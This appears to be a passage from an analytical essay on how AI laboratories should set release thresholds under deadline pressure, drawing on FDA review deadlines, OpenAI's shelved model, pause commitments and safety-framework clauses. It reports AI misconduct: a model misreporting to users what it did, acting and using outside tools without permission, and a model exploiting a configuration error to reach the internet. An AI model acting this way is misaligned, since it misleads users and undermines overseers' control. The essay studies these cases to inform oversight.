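Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return aimed to finish most reviews by fixed deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. It found that drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

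Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the differences were not statistically significant after correction. Carpenter's team corrected the data but stood by the general conclusion. A larger analysis that Carpenter and three other colleagues published in 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested to them that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

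Even if the association is real, haste may not fully explain it. Difficult applications take longer to review, so more of them would be decided near the deadline however carefully the staff worked. A borderline drug might have caused the same problems if the FDA had approved it three months later.

The deadlines also required the FDA only to reach a decision, and it could refuse approval or ask for more evidence. A laboratory with the same freedom can meet its deadline by choosing an older system, if it has kept one ready.

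### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI kept to a safety standard when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model within days or weeks. The model wrote better than earlier ones and was more capable of finishing long tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, sometimes misreporting to users what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

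The model's two faults are connected to its persistence, which also made it attractive. Beaumont (2026) wrote in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A committee that judged the model only by the tasks it finished would have seen mostly the benefit.

OpenAI was under considerable commercial pressure. The news came the day before its annual event for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, as Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. But talk of unsafe models was also worrying investors, which created pressure in the other direction. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so the delay hurt it much less than losing a race would hurt the laboratory in the running example.

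Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the standard was, because the press reports give neither the model's scores nor the scores it needed. OpenAI had said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, may be a repaired version of the model it held back. If OpenAI used the failed tests to guide the repairs, those tests were no longer held out.

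Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a sensible check but a weak standard, because the predecessor may itself be poor. AISI had found that GPT-6 Astra made more unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models. Small regressions can also add up. If each new model may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the last before anyone objects, five releases can make the models 10 points worse, much as NASA came to accept more and more damage. A fixed limit alongside the comparison would prevent this buildup.

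OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, describes safeguards in three stages: research, use by the company's employees, and release to the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI said that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases but makes the company more confident about going ahead.

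Some of the rules leave little room for argument during an incident. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. If the control system itself becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models stops. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught one using a configuration error to get limited internet access. With an automatic stop, nobody has to argue for stopping the work, but people still decide when to restart it.

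These precautions are expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing cost of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. In August, OpenAI also reported that tighter security had brought significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. When time is short, it can be tempting to drop a rule that people notice as a burden every day but whose benefit they can't see.

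### Promises to pause

In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not first put the required safety measures in place. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. It argued mainly that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do research on the most advanced systems. It also argued that testing had turned out to be too uncertain to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

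The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the reports but worried about the loss of clear thresholds. Without them, danger can rise gradually, with no particular moment that forces anyone to stop. Other critics object that a promise to pause matters only when competitors are pressing ahead, so withdrawing it for that reason defeats its purpose.

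The running example partly supports Anthropic's argument. If pausing lets the rival win, the laboratory gets 30 points instead of the 58 it could have with B. But a laboratory can pause training of a more powerful system and still compete by deploying the system it understands best.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a plan can be the best one when people announce it but not when they have to carry it out. A promise to pause may encourage rivals to hold back and governments to act. If they don't, keeping the promise only hurts the laboratory, and rivals who foresee this will not believe the promise.

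Several developers have written exceptions for this situation into their safety frameworks. The table compares the clauses in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Anthropic's policy before the change, and Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | When the clause applies | What the developer may do | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Another developer has built or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed it | Require weaker safeguards for that kind of risk | The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's |
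| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Another developer has passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or soon will | Require weaker safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar precautions | Decide not to adopt some of its own | The clause names none |

OpenAI's version is the hardest to misuse, because a rumour alone cannot trigger it. Suppose a laboratory hears four times a year that a rival is about to deploy a dangerous system, and each report has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 59 percent. A clause that covers what a rival will "soon" do could therefore easily lead the laboratory to weaken its safeguards by mistake.

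All such clauses assume that once one dangerous system exists, a second adds little risk, but that depends on how the two could fail. Suppose the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the laboratory's has a 2 percent chance with full safeguards and 10 percent without. If the systems fail independently, the total risk is 11.8 percent with the safeguards and 19 percent without them. Dropping the safeguards adds almost no risk only if the two systems would fail in the same circumstances.

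Even a requirement to stay safer than the rival lets every other developer lower its safety standards most of the way to those of the least careful one.

### What to settle in advance

A laboratory should first write down its threshold: which test it will use, how many times it will run it, what score it requires, and what it will do at each score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. That wording covers cases nobody foresaw, but it leaves the most contested judgement for the final days. A laboratory can keep the general wording and add numbers for the tests it already has.

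The rule also needs a default for unfinished tests. An unfinished test can be a sign of misalignment, because strange results take time to investigate. People who overlook this may use C as if its chance of being aligned were still 60 percent. Suppose tests finish on time for 90 percent of aligned systems and only 50 percent of misaligned ones. If C's tests are still running at the deadline, its chance of being aligned is about 23 percent. C is then worth 22 points and B about 51, so the default should be B.

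The default also affects how people behave during testing. If C goes ahead unless the tests find a fault, its supporters gain by slowing the tests down, while its opponents gain from delay if C has to pass first. The people who run the tests should therefore answer to neither group, and the two groups should agree on the timetable before the first result.

Someone must also have the power to stop a release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The advisers therefore depend on the executives who bear the consequences of delay. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

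Giving several people a veto involves the same trade-off as requiring two AI systems to approve an action. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60 percent chance of noticing a real danger and a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm, independently. If any one reviewer can stop a release, they miss 6 percent of real dangers and wrongly stop 27 percent of safe systems. If two must agree, they miss 35 percent and wrongly stop 3 percent. It therefore makes sense to let any one reviewer stop an irreversible step, but to require a majority to stop a limited trial.

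Objections also have to reach the person who makes the final decision. The senior NASA officials who approved the *Challenger* launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had first advised against it. A laboratory could require the decision maker to read the objections in their original wording and answer them in writing.

The committee should also list what may reopen a decision, such as a flaw in the test, a new incident or a confirmed launch by a rival. An approaching deadline should not count as new evidence. The standard for new candidates may rightly fall as a known deadline approaches, but the committee can work out that schedule beforehand.

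Changes to the rules need a similar limit. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin reported the same day that the company was rewriting its framework. OpenAI may have had good reason, since the old rules had not prevented its agents from breaking into outside systems. But a company that revises a rule just as a model approaches it will struggle to prove that the model did not influence the revision. The company could apply stricter rules immediately and looser ones only to later models.

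Outside review makes it harder for a company to change its rule quietly. Jackson approved of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but called it reckless to let companies make such decisions alone, since a competitor might exploit the delay and the next decision might go the other way. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. OpenAI already has outside parties test its most capable models, but testers who can only advise cannot hold a company to its rule. Outside authorities also face time pressure, as the dispute over the FDA's deadlines shows. A regulator would need the right to say "not yet" without the application being approved automatically.

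### The case for discretion

A fixed rule can also force a bad choice. If the laboratory may never use a system with less than 90 percent confidence, it must reject all three candidates and accept the rival's 30 points, although even A is worth 52.5. Whoever wrote that rule probably assumed that not deploying a system would be safe.

Rules about AI go out of date quickly. A test that was hard for last year's models may be useless for judging this year's, and a system may show a new kind of fault that no threshold covers. In such cases, a laboratory may stop only because it was free to use its own judgment. Precise limits also encourage people to aim just below them, for instance by splitting one large release into several small ones or choosing the test settings that give the lowest danger score.

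But discretion works best when the people who have it are calm, well informed and without a stake in the outcome, and near a deadline they may be none of these. One compromise is to allow exceptions but make them hard to use. The person who grants one would have to sign a public explanation, give an outside reviewer time to respond, and set an end date. The laboratory could then still deploy B when a rigid rule would let a worse system win the race. This would protect much less against a step nobody can undo, such as making a model's weights public, because ending the exception would not reverse it.
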